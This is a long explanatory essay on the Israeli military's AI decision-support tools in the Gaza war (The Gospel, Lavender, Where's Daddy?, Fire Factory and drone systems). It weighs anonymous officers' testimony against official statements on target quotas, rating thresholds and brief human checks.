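# AI targeting systems and the pressure for more targets in Israel's Gaza campaign

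## Why Israel built a system to produce targets faster

Israel's military used several software tools to choose what and whom to attack in Gaza during the war that began on 7 October 2023. The best known are The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which according to intelligence officers rates people by how likely they are to be militants. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) also covers "Where's Daddy?", which purports to show when a marked person is in a particular place, and a fourth tool that tracks mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. Such tools are usually called AI decision support systems. They analyse data and recommend an action, while a person formally makes the decision.

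The military and its critics agree that these tools produce targets quickly. In November 2023 the military's spokesperson credited The Gospel with producing them "at a fast pace". The two sides disagree about what happened to human checking at that pace, and about who or what set the pace. The history behind the second question starts about ten years before the war.

### Where the accounts come from

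Most of the detail about the wartime use of the software comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an online magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. *'A mass assassination factory'*, published on 30 November 2023, covered The Gospel and the bombing of homes and high-rises. It drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, Palestinian testimony and official statements. *'Lavender'*, published on 3 April 2024, drew on six intelligence officers who had all served in the current war and worked first-hand with AI targeting. They were better placed to describe the software's wartime use than some of the earlier seven, whose direct knowledge came partly from previous operations. All thirteen accounts are anonymous. The military denies that it uses AI to decide who is a militant and says an analyst independently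 examines every target.

The Guardian published a report on Lavender the same day, *‘The machine did it coldly’* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), and had also covered The Gospel. +972 had shared its officers' accounts with the newspaper, as Fortune (2024) notes, so the Guardian's Lavender story shows that a second newsroom found the same testimony credible, but it does not add new witnesses. A Washington Post investigation from late 2024, which the NZ Herald republished, adds some sources of its own.

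Much of the story before the war needs no anonymous officer at all, because senior commanders told it in public, and with some pride.

### The target bank and the shortage

Here, a target is a file that gives a place, some link between that place and an armed group, and an estimate of how many civilians a strike would probably kill. The target bank is the stock of approved files that an air force can act on. Intelligence staff build it up before a war, because each file used to take a lot of work. Officers told +972 Magazine that before Israel could kill one man in his home, someone had to cross-check the evidence that he was a senior commander, find his address and contact details, and establish when he was at home. The military uses the word "incrimination" for establishing that a person is a militant who may be attacked.

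A target bank that fills this slowly can run out within weeks. Intelligence officers who served in earlier Gaza operations told +972 Magazine that the air force, attacking 100 to 200 targets a day, had nothing of military value left to hit after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. At that rate, it would have hit 2,100 to 4,200 targets in 2014 and 1,000 to 2,000 in 2021, including any that staff added during the fighting. The 2014 war lasted 51 days, so by this account the air force was short of targets of military value for the last month.

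The air force had meanwhile been working to strike faster. Levitt's *Israeli Air Force Re-Organization Aims for Expanded Capacity* describes a Defense News interview with Brig. Gen. Amikam Norkin, then chief of air operations, after the eight-day Gaza operation of November 2012. Israel had hit 1,500 targets in that operation, and a new programme, Expanding Attack Capacity, aimed to identify and attack 15,000 in a similar conflict, which works out at nearly 1,900 a day. Norkin was thinking mainly of Hezbollah in Lebanon, on Israel's northern front, and he set the goal in terms of the number of targets "to be destroyed every day". To sustain that rate, the air force would need a steady supply of target files.

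The military can address a shortage of targets "of military value" in two ways. Analysts can find more of what the rules already allow, or commanders can loosen the rules. The 2019 reform, at least as commanders described it, was an attempt at the first. Officers say commanders loosened the rules in the weeks after 7 October 2023. In earlier wars, they say, the military marked only senior operatives for attack in their homes, and the list ran to a few dozen people. Israel estimates that Hamas has about 30,000 members in Gaza, and a target bank that includes all of their homes will not run out in three weeks, whatever software the staff use.

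### The Targets Administrative Division

In March 2019 Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate set up a unit solely to produce targets. English-language sources translate its name as the Targets Administrative Division, the Targeting Directorate or the Targets Center. It has hundreds of officers and soldiers. Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, writes in *Israel's Targeting AI* that Israel created the unit because the air force kept running out of targets after a few weeks of fighting. Its staff combine drone footage, intercepted communications, surveillance data, open sources and records of people's movements to build a bank of targets in advance.

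The division relied mostly on sensors the military already had. Aviv Kochavi, chief of staff from 2019 until January 2023, said in a speech in late 2022 that the military "almost didn't have to build new sensors". It connected its existing ones to AI and, by his account in JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’*, was then finding as many targets in a month or two, depending on the front, as it used to find in a year.

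He gave a far more dramatic figure after he left office, in Ynet's *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, an interview that The Jewish Press (2024) dates to 30 June 2023. He said that Israel used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year, but that during the fighting of May 2021 the new "machine" created 100 in one day, and the military attacked half of them.

That comparison is probably a poor measure of what the software added. At 50 targets a year, Israel would have needed thirty years to assemble the 1,500 it struck in Gaza in November 2012, so 50 cannot have been the normal output before the reform. It may describe a year with unusually few targets, and in +972's translation of the same interview Kochavi says only that there were times in Gaza when the number was that low. He also compares a year, presumably a quiet one, with a day of war, when militants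 move and fire, revealing positions that no analyst could have found a month before. His earlier figure implies that the work became six to twelve times faster. That figure covers other fronts too, but it is much more believable than the 730 times implied by the Gaza comparison.

Kochavi's account of the short 2021 war is also hard to reconcile with what the officers said. He said that 100 new targets arrived each day and half of them were not attacked. The officers said the air force ran out of worthwhile targets within ten days, two years after the division had opened. Both accounts can be true if the unattacked targets came too late, were not approved or were not worth bombing. Kochavi did not say whether this was the case. If it was, the number of targets produced was already a poor guide to how many useful ones the air force had.

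Commanders and officials still counted targets. In 2021 an officer in the military's computing branch told the Jerusalem Post that AI had let the military significantly enlarge its target bank, and described a new centre that produced hundreds of targets as the fighting developed (Ahronheim, *The IDF at the Forefront of Artificial Intelligence*). Bob (2023), in *Inside the IDF's Intelligence Target Bank Headquarters*, reports from the newspaper's visit there that staff could confirm a new target in three minutes, down from 24 hours, and that the bank for Lebanon had grown from hundreds of targets to thousands. A senior official in charge of the bank told the newspaper that year that the military could, for the first time, generate targets faster than it attacked them. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023) describes an earlier briefing that portrayed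 the military as "shattering barriers and records".

Commanders promised care as well as volume, from the same data and the same staff. Bob reports that the military believed its standards were higher than ever, and that target staff, mostly in their mid-twenties, complete an intense three-month course. Kochavi's favourite example in 2022 was a strike on one floor of a seven-storey building that destroyed the ammunition stored there, hurt no bystanders and left the building standing. He claimed that Israel's recent Gaza operations had the lowest ratio of civilian to combatant deaths in the world.

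Kochavi told Ynet that a senior colleague had once cut him off with "Enough already, artificial intelligence doesn't win wars", and that after May 2021 he went back to the man and asked, "So, what were you saying?" Later in the interview, he warned that people might one day lose their role in decisions to AI without noticing.

### "The Human-Machine Team"

The fullest argument for producing targets by machine is *The Human-Machine Team*, a book published in English in 2021 under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." Its author was Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence and cyber unit. +972 says that five people in the unit confirmed that he wrote it, and the Guardian named him in 2024, after what it described as a security breach on his part. He announced his resignation that September, according to Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation*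 (2024).

Sariel argues that an army in wartime collects more information than its analysts can read, and that however many people work on it, "you still cannot produce enough targets per day". He calls this a "human bottleneck", which limits both the search for new targets and the decisions that approve them. He proposes a machine that takes in as much varied data as possible (images, phone contacts, social media connections, battlefield reports) and looks for features that known militants share. People choose the features at first, and later the machine finds its own. Sariel expects such a system to produce tens of thousands of targets. In a passage that Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* (2025) quotes, he envisions 80,000 targets ready before combat and 1,500 new ones every day during a war. He says a human would still make the final decision to attack.

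That last assurance is the weak point in the argument. If approval is one of the two bottlenecks and a person must still approve each target, the only way to ease it is for each approval to take less of that person's time. By a rough calculation, at the three minutes each that the target bank's staff were quoting in 2023, 1,500 confirmations take 75 hours, which ten people can get through in a day. At one hour each, they take 1,500 hours, or nearly 190 people working eight-hour shifts. A division with hundreds of staff could reach Sariel's daily figure at either pace, but only the three-minute pace would leave most of them free for other work.

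Sariel's book is not a military order and does not mention Lavender by name, so it may not describe what Israel actually built. +972 found his "target machine" similar to the system that its sources described. It also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, "Col. Yoav", presented a tool that picks out people who resemble known militants, and said that the military had first used it in May 2021. Sylvia thinks it unlikely that even Israel's military would trust software to create finished targets. He finds it more plausible that the machine picks out patterns in the data and people then make the target, though he grants that even this smaller role would speed the division up. Either way, by 2021 the head of Israel's largest intelligence unit had written that people could not produce enough targets per day and that this problem needed solving.

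### The attack and the air campaign

On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel, killed around 1,200 people and abducted about 240. Less than a year earlier, in the speech in which he praised the targets centre, Kochavi had said that Hamas was "not even thinking of responding" to Israeli strikes. Israel began bombing Gaza on the day of the attack, with the declared aim of eradicating Hamas. The military said it dropped 6,000 bombs in the first five days. On 13 October it told the some 1.1 million people in northern Gaza to leave, and a ground invasion followed. A ceasefire took effect on 10 October 2025. By that December Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 Palestinians killed, without separating fighters from civilians.

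The target bank was under strain almost at once. According to Ynet's *Seek and destroy*, the division entered the war with several thousand Gaza targets and then produced about 150 a day, more than Kochavi's 100 but a tenth of what Sariel had imagined. By the military's figures, the air force hit more than 500 targets a day in the first five days. Other units may have found targets of their own, which would narrow the gap, but the claim from earlier in the year that Israel could now make targets faster than it attacked them did not hold at this tempo. According to the Washington Post's reporting in the NZ Herald, the military turned to The Gospel to keep up the pace, as it could quickly generate hundreds more targets. Two people familiar with the operation said that refilling the bank this way let the bombing continue uninterrupted.

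### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight, puts three duties on anyone who plans an attack. Israel has not joined the 1977 treaty that spells them out, but they bind every state as customary law, and the Israeli military says it is committed to international law.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. If it is unclear whether a person is a civilian, they must treat him as one. A militant asleep at home can still be a lawful target, but his family and neighbours keep their protection.

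The rule of proportionality covers those neighbours. Commanders must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. The law sets no numerical limit. The test is what a reasonable commander would have expected beforehand with the information available. The target's military value therefore matters, and a death toll that might be considered proportionate for a brigade commander is much harder to defend for a junior operative.

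Taking precautions means that those who plan a strike must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose the weapon and timing that spare the most civilians, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the information behind it turns out to be wrong.

Speed strains this third duty most, because verification takes time and "feasible" can be interpreted loosely. Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University and a former Israeli intelligence analyst, told Arab News that the laws of war presuppose an iterative process among the people who make a targeting decision, and that the number of targets would have made proper verification impossible. An officer with hundreds of files waiting may have no time to look harder at any one of them. But the number of files depends partly on how many targets his superiors have asked for, and it is doubtful that an army can excuse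 inadequate verification by citing a shortage of time that its own quota created.

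## How the systems are said to turn data into strikes

Different programs handled different steps in turning raw data into strikes in Gaza. According to officers and the military itself, some suggested buildings or people as targets, some tracked marked people to an address, and others estimated how many civilians were nearby or planned the flights. These accounts come from people who used the tools, a few military publications, and outsiders who had to infer the rest. Human Rights Watch had no access to Lavender and could not document when or where the military used any of the tools it assessed.

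### The Gospel recommends a building

Tal Mimran, a lecturer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who worked for the Israeli government on targeting in earlier operations, told NPR in December 2023 that other AI systems collect and classify intelligence before it reaches The Gospel. He said The Gospel is the last system in the process and makes a recommendation to an analyst.

Its exact inputs are not public. Blaise Misztal, vice president of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a Washington think tank that favours close military ties with Israel, told NPR that they probably include phone messages, satellite imagery, drone footage and seismic sensors. The Jerusalem Post's summary of a Washington Post investigation also mentions intercepted communications and satellite footage. The volume of data must be very large. Responsible Statecraft, citing +972, reports that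 three intelligence sources said Amazon's cloud business provides the Military Intelligence Directorate with a server farm to store it.

Drawing on media reports, Human Rights Watch lists the kinds of target the systems produce: military sites, including tunnels; the family homes of suspected militants; and "power targets", the high-rises and public buildings that officers say the military struck mainly to put pressure on the population. The division between The Gospel for buildings and Lavender for people was probably less neat in practice than the usual accounts suggest, including IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Barcelona institute for Mediterranean studies. Mimran's list of possible Gospel targets includes individual fighters and rocket launchers, and the military has said the tool's targets in 2021 included moving targets.

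*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (Israel Defense Forces [IDF], 2024) presents The Gospel and Lavender as data-processing tools that support analysts. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), which summarises that account, The Gospel points analysts towards objects that may be connected to an armed group, and the analyst must then investigate independently and obtain an authorised officer's approval. The NZ Herald reports that an intelligence official described the same approval requirement to the Washington Post. According to a military blog post of 2 November 2023, the targets division sends approved targets to the air force and navy, and directly to ground commanders through an app called Pillar of Fire on their military smartphones.

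Nobody outside the military can say how much the analyst's review changes, because outsiders don't know what share of recommendations analysts reject. It is also unclear how much of the bombing began with The Gospel. NPR reported that about 200, or 13 percent, of the 1,500 targets Israel struck in Gaza in May 2021 came from it. Kochavi's figure of 100 new targets a day would total about 1,100 over that war's eleven days. If both numbers are right, most of the division's targets did not come from The Gospel. For the war that began in 2023, NPR could not establish how many of the tool's recommendations led to strikes.

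### Lavender rates a person

Three sources describe how Lavender, or something very like it, works: the six officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, a 2023 lecture by "Col. Yoav" of Unit 8200, and Sariel's book. They agree on the main steps.

The military starts with people it already believes to be members of the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender then looks for other people who share their features, as Sariel's proposed machine would. According to the officers, it uses surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. Sariel writes of "hundreds and thousands" of possible features, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. It is a reasonable guess that Lavender used these features.

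Human Rights Watch identifies the method in the lecture as "positive unlabeled learning" and believes that the tool Yoav described was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. The software receives data on a group labelled as known militants and a much larger unlabelled group, which contains both civilians and militants who have not yet been found. It learns what distinguishes the labelled group and scores everyone else by how closely they resemble it.

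Strictly speaking, such a program estimates the chance that someone is a militant *whom Israel already knows about*. If the known militants are a random sample of all militants, there is a simple relation between that and the number the military wants:

P(known militant | features) = c × P(militant | features)

Here c is the share of militants that Israel has already identified. If it has identified one in five, even a man whose features occur only among militants gets a score of 0.2. The scores still rank people correctly, but they are not probabilities until someone estimates c and corrects for it. No public source shows whether the military did this, so readers can't assume that a man rated 80 has an 80 percent chance of being a militant.

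The random-sample assumption also looks doubtful. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that "we didn't know who the junior operatives were", because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. If the labelled examples were mostly commanders and other men already under watch, the software was trained on one kind of militant and then used to find another. B.'s remark is hard to reconcile with the Guardian's report in December 2023 that the targets division had helped to build a database of 30,000 to 40,000 suspected militants in recent years, though many of those entries may have been little more than names.

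Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn a ranking into a list of targets. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," Yoav said in the lecture. B. said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, but that "the numbers changed all the time" depending on where the threshold was set, and that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days when they had run out of targets. The peak figure is 1.6 percent of Gaza's population and exceeds Israel's estimate of 30,000 Hamas members, although Lavender also covers Islamic Jihad. The thresholds have never become public.

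B. also said that officers sometimes defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, and that the machine then brought up police officers and civil defence personnel. This has a different effect from lowering the threshold, though he talks about the two as though they were the same. A lower threshold adds people who resemble militants less closely, while a broader definition changes what the software looks for, so a policeman can get a high rating because he closely matches the policemen among the examples. Raising the threshold again removes the weak matches but leaves him on the list.

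According to the officers, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war. Staff then checked a sample of several hundred of its targets by hand, found it 90 percent accurate, and received approval to adopt its lists wholesale. After that, the officers say, staff checked only whether a junior suspect was a man.

The military rejects this account. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes its statement that Lavender is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Mimran and another Israeli academic, Gal Dahan, say that tools like Lavender are only "a very preliminary" part of the process. Both claims could be true of the formal rules without showing what officers did with the output. The military's broader denial, made to the Guardian and reported by Fortune, is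 harder to accept. It said it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", yet Yoav had described such a system in his lecture. That system may be separate from the database called Lavender, but the military did have a rating tool before the war.

### How the training data can mislead

One of +972's sources, who worked with the military data science team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers, employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, in the training data. Civil defence crews put out fires and dig people out of rubble, and they are civilians under the laws of war. He worried that software trained on their communications would also give higher ratings to other people with similar phone use, many of them civilians. This is one man's testimony about a dataset that no outsider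 has seen, but B., who used the finished tool, also said that civil defence personnel turned up in the results.

JINSA's after-action study of the May 2021 war found a different fault. The system had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the military had discarded intelligence that analysts had examined and judged not to show a target. If analysts suspect that a metal workshop makes rockets but find that it makes window frames, its file is especially useful for training because the workshop looked like a target and was not one. If the military discards that file, the software has no such example to learn from and may well recommend the same workshop again. Positive unlabeled learning can run without confirmed non-targets, but it still loses the information in these near misses. Misztal told NPR he hoped the military had since fixed the problem. JINSA is sympathetic to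 Israel's military and had no obvious reason to invent this fault, so the finding deserves some weight, at least for 2021.

In peacetime, changing phones and addresses often might be a sign that someone is hiding, but ordinary families did both after the evacuation order of 13 October 2023. "In war, Palestinians change phones all the time," one of the officers said. A model trained on peacetime behaviour would classify some of this as suspicious unless someone retrained it or removed those features. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use. Correcting it would also require reliable information about who the people in the bombed houses had been, which is difficult to collect from the air.

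The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged residents who shared a name and nickname with an operative, or who used a device that had once belonged to one. An automatic mechanism matched phone numbers to their owners, but one source said that nobody could rely on it completely. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a suspect had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man".

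### Where's Daddy? waits for him to come home

To bomb a man at home, the air force needs to know where he lives and when he is there. The officers told +972 that finding the address was easy, because nearly everyone in Gaza had a private house and the surveillance systems could link people to houses automatically. To learn when a man was home, the military used several tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?" Officers entered the names into the software, which followed thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his house. The officer then marked the house for bombing.

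According to this account, the tracking lists held several thousand people in the first two weeks: members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, Hamas anti-tank operatives, and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. Some weeks later, they included everyone Lavender had marked. Relatively low-ranking officers could decide whom to add.

Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, so Where's Daddy? is better corroborated than much else in the officers' testimony. It could not confirm any other technical detail. It also argues that phone location is too inaccurate to justify a strike. The common methods either estimate a phone's position from the cell towers it can reach or obtain its GPS data, and Human Rights Watch considers neither precise enough to rely on alone. Even an exact position would locate the phone, but not necessarily the person being targeted.

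A strike on a junior suspect depends on four inferences: that the man is a militant, that the phone is his, that the phone is in this particular house, and that he will still be there when the bomb lands. The real accuracy rates are unknown, but if each inference were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, about 81% of strikes would hit a militant at home. The officers said that houses were sometimes hit when the target was not inside, because nobody had checked in real time.

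### Estimating who else is there

Before a strike, the military has to estimate how many civilians it will probably kill, and one tool for this is a map. In October 2023 the military showed journalists an office at its southern command in Beersheba where large screens displayed Gaza divided into 620 blocks, each coloured by how many of its residents had left. The system tracked more than a million mobile phones, mainly by cell tower. Officers said it helped them decide what forces could do in each area and which weapons they could use. A senior military source told the Guardian that the measurement was "very accurate" and compared the green, yellow and red colouring to a traffic light.

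Human Rights Watch disputes the tool's accuracy. Cell towers give only rough position estimates even in normal conditions, and in this war Israel had cut the power lines, Gaza's only power station had run out of fuel, and bombing had badly damaged the phone network. A phone may therefore fall silent because its owner has moved south, because its battery is flat or because the nearest tower has been destroyed. Software that treated every silent phone as a departure would count too few civilians, which is more dangerous than counting too many. Counting people as gone only when their phones reappeared elsewhere could reduce the error, but it is not known whether the military's tool did this.

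Phones are also an imperfect stand-in for people. Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before the war, fewer than one for every two residents, and small children do not usually have phones.

In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looks like some of the underlying data, which the military had apparently left by mistake in the source code of its public evacuation website. For each of the 620 blocks, the data listed population figures, movements of civilians, the presence of Israeli forces, a running total of attacks and the surnames of the largest extended families. The population figures were consistent with a ten-year-old census, and the troop positions matched the situation in mid-November 2023. Human Rights Watch could not definitively confirm where the data came from or how the military used it. However, the data resembles what journalists saw in Beersheba, and the military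 appears to have used it to project civilian harm as well as to monitor the evacuation.

Even if every number is right, a block's average is a poor guide to how many people are in one house. A block held about 3,700 people on average before the war. If half of them have left, applying the block's rate to a house where ten people used to live gives five. But families mostly leave or stay together, so the true figure is more likely to be ten or none, and ten becomes much more likely if the tracking software has just reported that the father came home. According to +972, automated software miscounted the civilians in individual households. B. said that in the first week officers "didn't really count people" because they could not tell who was at home.

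### Choosing the bomb and planning the flight

Three officers told +972 that the military used only unguided bombs on junior operatives, to save the more expensive ones. One said this meant the military normally did not strike a suspect who lived in a high-rise, because hitting a single flat there takes an expensive precision weapon. In a building of a few floors, an unguided bomb would bring down the whole structure. In its April 2024 statement to the Guardian, the military replied that the clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided and that trained pilots can also deliver unguided bombs with high precision. Both accounts can be true, since most munitions across the campaign could be precision-guided even if those used on junior operatives were not.

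Fire Factory helps plan strikes once targets have been approved, so it has no part in deciding who is a militant. According to a Bloomberg report from before the war, it calculates munition loads, ranks targets, assigns them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule, which cuts the work from hours to minutes. IEMed dates its first use in combat to the 2021 operations in Gaza. When planning a wave of strikes takes minutes, the supply of approved targets, rather than planning, again limits the pace of the campaign. How Fire Factory ranks targets, and whether it uses the civilian estimates when it does, is not public.

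People can still stop an attack after the aircraft take off. *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, a September 2026 article in The Jerusalem Post, reports that trained air force officers and military lawyers take part in targeting decisions. It says the air force in some cases steered missiles away from Hamas members after launch because civilians had unexpectedly come close. The article was published after the documentary *NAZA* accused the military of handing its discretion to AI. It does not name its sources for these claims or say how many missiles were diverted. This kind of check works best when someone is watching the target live, and cameras do not show a family asleep indoors.

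### What Haaretz's documents added in 2026

In June 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported on internal military documents about the drones that had been flying over Gaza and Lebanon since 2023. *Comment les drones israéliens génèrent des cibles au-dessus de Gaza* (Benjakob, 2026), a French version of that report, describes a previously unknown system called Server in the Sky. It runs on a computer aboard the Hermes 450 and Hermes 900 drones, made by the Israeli company Elbit Systems. The software analyses data from the drone's cameras and sensors, detects and classifies possible targets, and either keeps tracking them or passes them to a command centre, pilots or ground troops. It also divides work among the drones, so that another takes over when cloud blocks one drone's view.

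A second system uses ten cameras on one drone to film 80 square kilometres at a time, about a quarter of the Gaza Strip. It keeps the footage, so analysts can later trace a moving object back to where it started. According to the documents, the system was highly effective at generating targets and intelligence.

Unlike Lavender, these drones find targets from what a camera can see at that moment, such as a fighter waiting in ambush. Their main task was close support for troops in built-up areas. Senior officers told Haaretz that the system was very precise and let the air force hit enemy fighters within a few dozen metres of Israeli soldiers. A camera cannot establish that a man at home with his children belongs to Hamas, so this disclosure has little bearing on the strikes that officers described to +972.

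Haaretz's English text, quoted in The Canary (2026), describes the algorithm as "deciding whether to track them or pass them on". This determines who receives information, not whether to fire, and Benjakob writes that a human is clearly in the loop. The military replied, in Kikar HaShabbat's *המסמכים נחשפים* (2026), that the technology is an aid and does not replace human judgement. Still, the people involved can only judge what the software forwards to them. The documents refer to "AI-based recommendations and decisions" without specifying them, and to automatic "gatekeepers" whose function Benjakob could not determine. They also praise the drones in promotional language. The documents are good evidence that the military had these functions, but weaker evidence that the functions worked well.

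The drones feed data into a larger system that the military calls its operational data and AI factory. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *كيف تستغل إسرائيل الذكاء الاصطناعي في العدوان على إيران ولبنان؟*, relaying a March 2026 Haaretz report, describes it as a shared cloud developed during the Gaza war. It combines video, text and audio and makes the result available to every branch. Individual units can now build their own applications on it, and a newer program for planning and coordinating attacks already runs on it. Sources told Haaretz that the factory also processes attack plans and targets. According to Haaretz, this was the first time the military had acknowledged that its AI infrastructure handles data for attack as well as defence.

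## What officers said about pressure and checking, and how well it is supported

Military documents describe what the software can do, but the main evidence for how staff used it and what their superiors demanded of them is still the testimony of anonymous officers who spoke to +972 Magazine. The military has confirmed none of their specific claims about pressure or checking, though it has made more general admissions. Its spokesperson, Daniel Hagari, said two days after the Hamas attack that the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy". In 2024 the military acknowledged to the New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement after 7 October, but insisted that its forces had kept to the law, according to the Australian outlet Country News. Those statements make a hurried and permissive campaign easier to believe, but they don't show what analysts did with the names on their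 screens. Some of the claims about the analysts' work come from several witnesses, and others from only one.

| Claim | Who made it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Staff felt that superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced | One person who worked in the targets division | One source |
| Superiors demanded more targets | Officer B., who says they shouted; people who spoke to the New York Times | Several sources for the pressure, one for the shouting |
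| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four officers | Several sources |
| Officers lowered the rating threshold on days without targets | Officer B. | One source |
| An officer added about 1,200 people to a tracking system because attacks had slowed | The officer himself | One source |
| Staff checked only that a junior suspect was male | Officer B. and at least one other officer | Several sources |
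| That check took 20 seconds | Officer B. | One source |

### "Bring us more targets"

The claim about being judged by numbers comes from someone who worked in the Targets Administrative Division. He told +972 Magazine in 2023 that staff worked through a checklist, "like a factory", with no time to look into a target in depth, and that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". He was describing how the job felt and did not mention a quota or a formal appraisal. He may also have been talking about the years before the war. A former intelligence officer told the magazine that the emphasis was "on quantity and not on quality". This is consistent with the first account, but he was describing the whole system, not how superiors assessed their staff.

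The army called up B., the senior officer who used Lavender, immediately after 7 October, and he served in a target operation room. +972 Magazine quotes him as saying that superiors constantly pressed his team for more targets and "really shouted at us", and that the team had finished its existing targets very quickly. He did not say who shouted or how high up the demand began. Some of the pressure also came from people around him. B. remembered them being frustrated that they weren't attacking enough, on days when, by his account, another thousand Gazans had died.

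Other officers described the mood in similar terms. A., who also worked in a target operation room, summed up his instructions as "Whatever you can, you bomb." D. spoke of "hysteria in the professional ranks". One person interviewed in 2023 said a senior intelligence officer had told subordinates the goal was to kill as many Hamas operatives as possible. The same person said officers sometimes struck on a rough phone location to save the time it would have taken to get a better one. These accounts describe pressure to strike rather than pressure to produce target files, but the first soon leads to the second, because an air force that has used up its files can't strike more until someone writes new ones.

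The best corroboration came in December 2024 from the New York Times, which interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to select and vet targets. According to the American news site Common Dreams, the Times found that the air force "raced through" a database of hundreds of extensively vetted militants and military sites, and that there was then pressure to find thousands of new targets quickly. (Ynet put the number of Gaza targets ready at the start of the war at several thousand, so the two figures probably refer to different lists.) The Times's account matches B.'s on both the shortage and the pressure that followed. Neither the Times nor +972 published its witnesses' names, so a few of them may have spoken to both, but the Times's group of more than 25 people who worked on targets is much larger than +972's six. The pressure is therefore well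 supported, though only B. mentions shouting.

### Widening the pool when strikes slowed

No other officer has publicly backed B.'s claim that staff attacked at a lower threshold on days without targets. Yoav partly supported it in a 2023 lecture by confirming that staff set the threshold themselves, so they could do what B. describes. Yoav did not indicate whether they did so because the day's list had run out.

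The man who added the 1,200 names gives somewhat stronger support, because he describes officers reacting the same way with a different tool. He told +972 that officers added more people to Where's Daddy? and similar tracking systems whenever the pace of assassinations dropped. One day he added about 1,200 "totally of my own accord", because the number of attacks had decreased. This made sense to him at the time, but looking back he called it a serious decision and said that such decisions "were not made at high levels".

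He had little to gain by inventing this, since it reflects badly on him. His account also differs from those in which commanders shouted for targets, because nobody ordered him to do anything. He apparently felt that he ought to keep up the pace of attacks. The whole targets division was producing about 150 Gaza targets a day, so the 1,200 he added on his own equalled about eight days of its output. But those were names on a watch list, not finished target files, and nobody has said how many of them the air force went on to attack.

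He is probably a second witness who confirms B.'s account. But +972 identifies only some speakers by a letter, so an unlettered quotation could come from an officer who appears under his letter elsewhere in the article. The same uncertainty applies to several quotations below.

The figure of 37,000 marked people is better supported, because four of the six officers gave it. The military's spokesperson denied that any such kill list existed. Even if the four officers are right, 37,000 is the number of people Lavender marked, which is much larger than the number the air force attacked. B. spoke of "thousands" killed.

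The size of the list is hard to reconcile with B.'s complaint about running out of targets. C., who used several of the automated programs, said that nobody minded when a strike fell through, because another 36,000 targets were waiting. The two may have been talking about different weeks, since the total kept changing. Officers could also have had a long list but few targets they were allowed to bomb. Before they could bomb a marked man's house, he had to be at home and the number of civilians they expected to kill had to be within the current limit. B. said that when commanders cut that limit, his team found it "really difficult" to attack, because whole families were at home. Lowering the rating threshold on such a day would give officers more men to wait for, a few of whom would be in houses with fewer people. If this is what happened, the staff had plenty of suspects and were widening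 the list to get around the limit on civilian deaths.

### Twenty seconds

Several officers said that staff checked only the sex of a junior suspect. The armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said that listening to the suspect's voice was enough, and that staff had checked more at first, but "at some point we relied on the automatic system". One source added that Lavender had marked some minors, and a check for sex would not have removed a teenage boy.

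Only B. said how long the check took. "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," he said, and he did dozens a day, with "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Permission to bomb still depended on an examination of the expected harm to civilians, so the 20 seconds cover only the check on the man's identity. It is doubtful how much protection that examination gave, at least early on, since B. also said that in the first week officers attacked "almost without considering collateral damage".

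B. and others seem to be describing a decision that junior suspects did not deserve more than a short check. The length of B.'s own queue was probably not the reason. Sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, and at five minutes each they would take five hours, which would be hard but possible to fit into a day alongside his other duties. B. says the procedure took hold once staff had concluded that Lavender was right most of the time. Another officer, who defended it, said he would verify a senior commander, but "you don't want to invest manpower and time" in a junior militant, and he accepted that this meant sometimes attacking the wrong person. A source who had used Lavender said that "mistakes were treated statistically", so officers could go ahead without knowing whether it was right about a particular man. Demand for targets may well have produced that policy, but the policy would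 have applied even when officers had few targets to check.

The military says an analyst examined every junior suspect independently. If that is true, B. is wrong about much more than the number of seconds. Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, noted in Opinio Juris in April 2024 that the military had not explicitly denied the 20-second figure. This is weak evidence for it, since armed forces often decline to discuss how long a step in their procedures takes.

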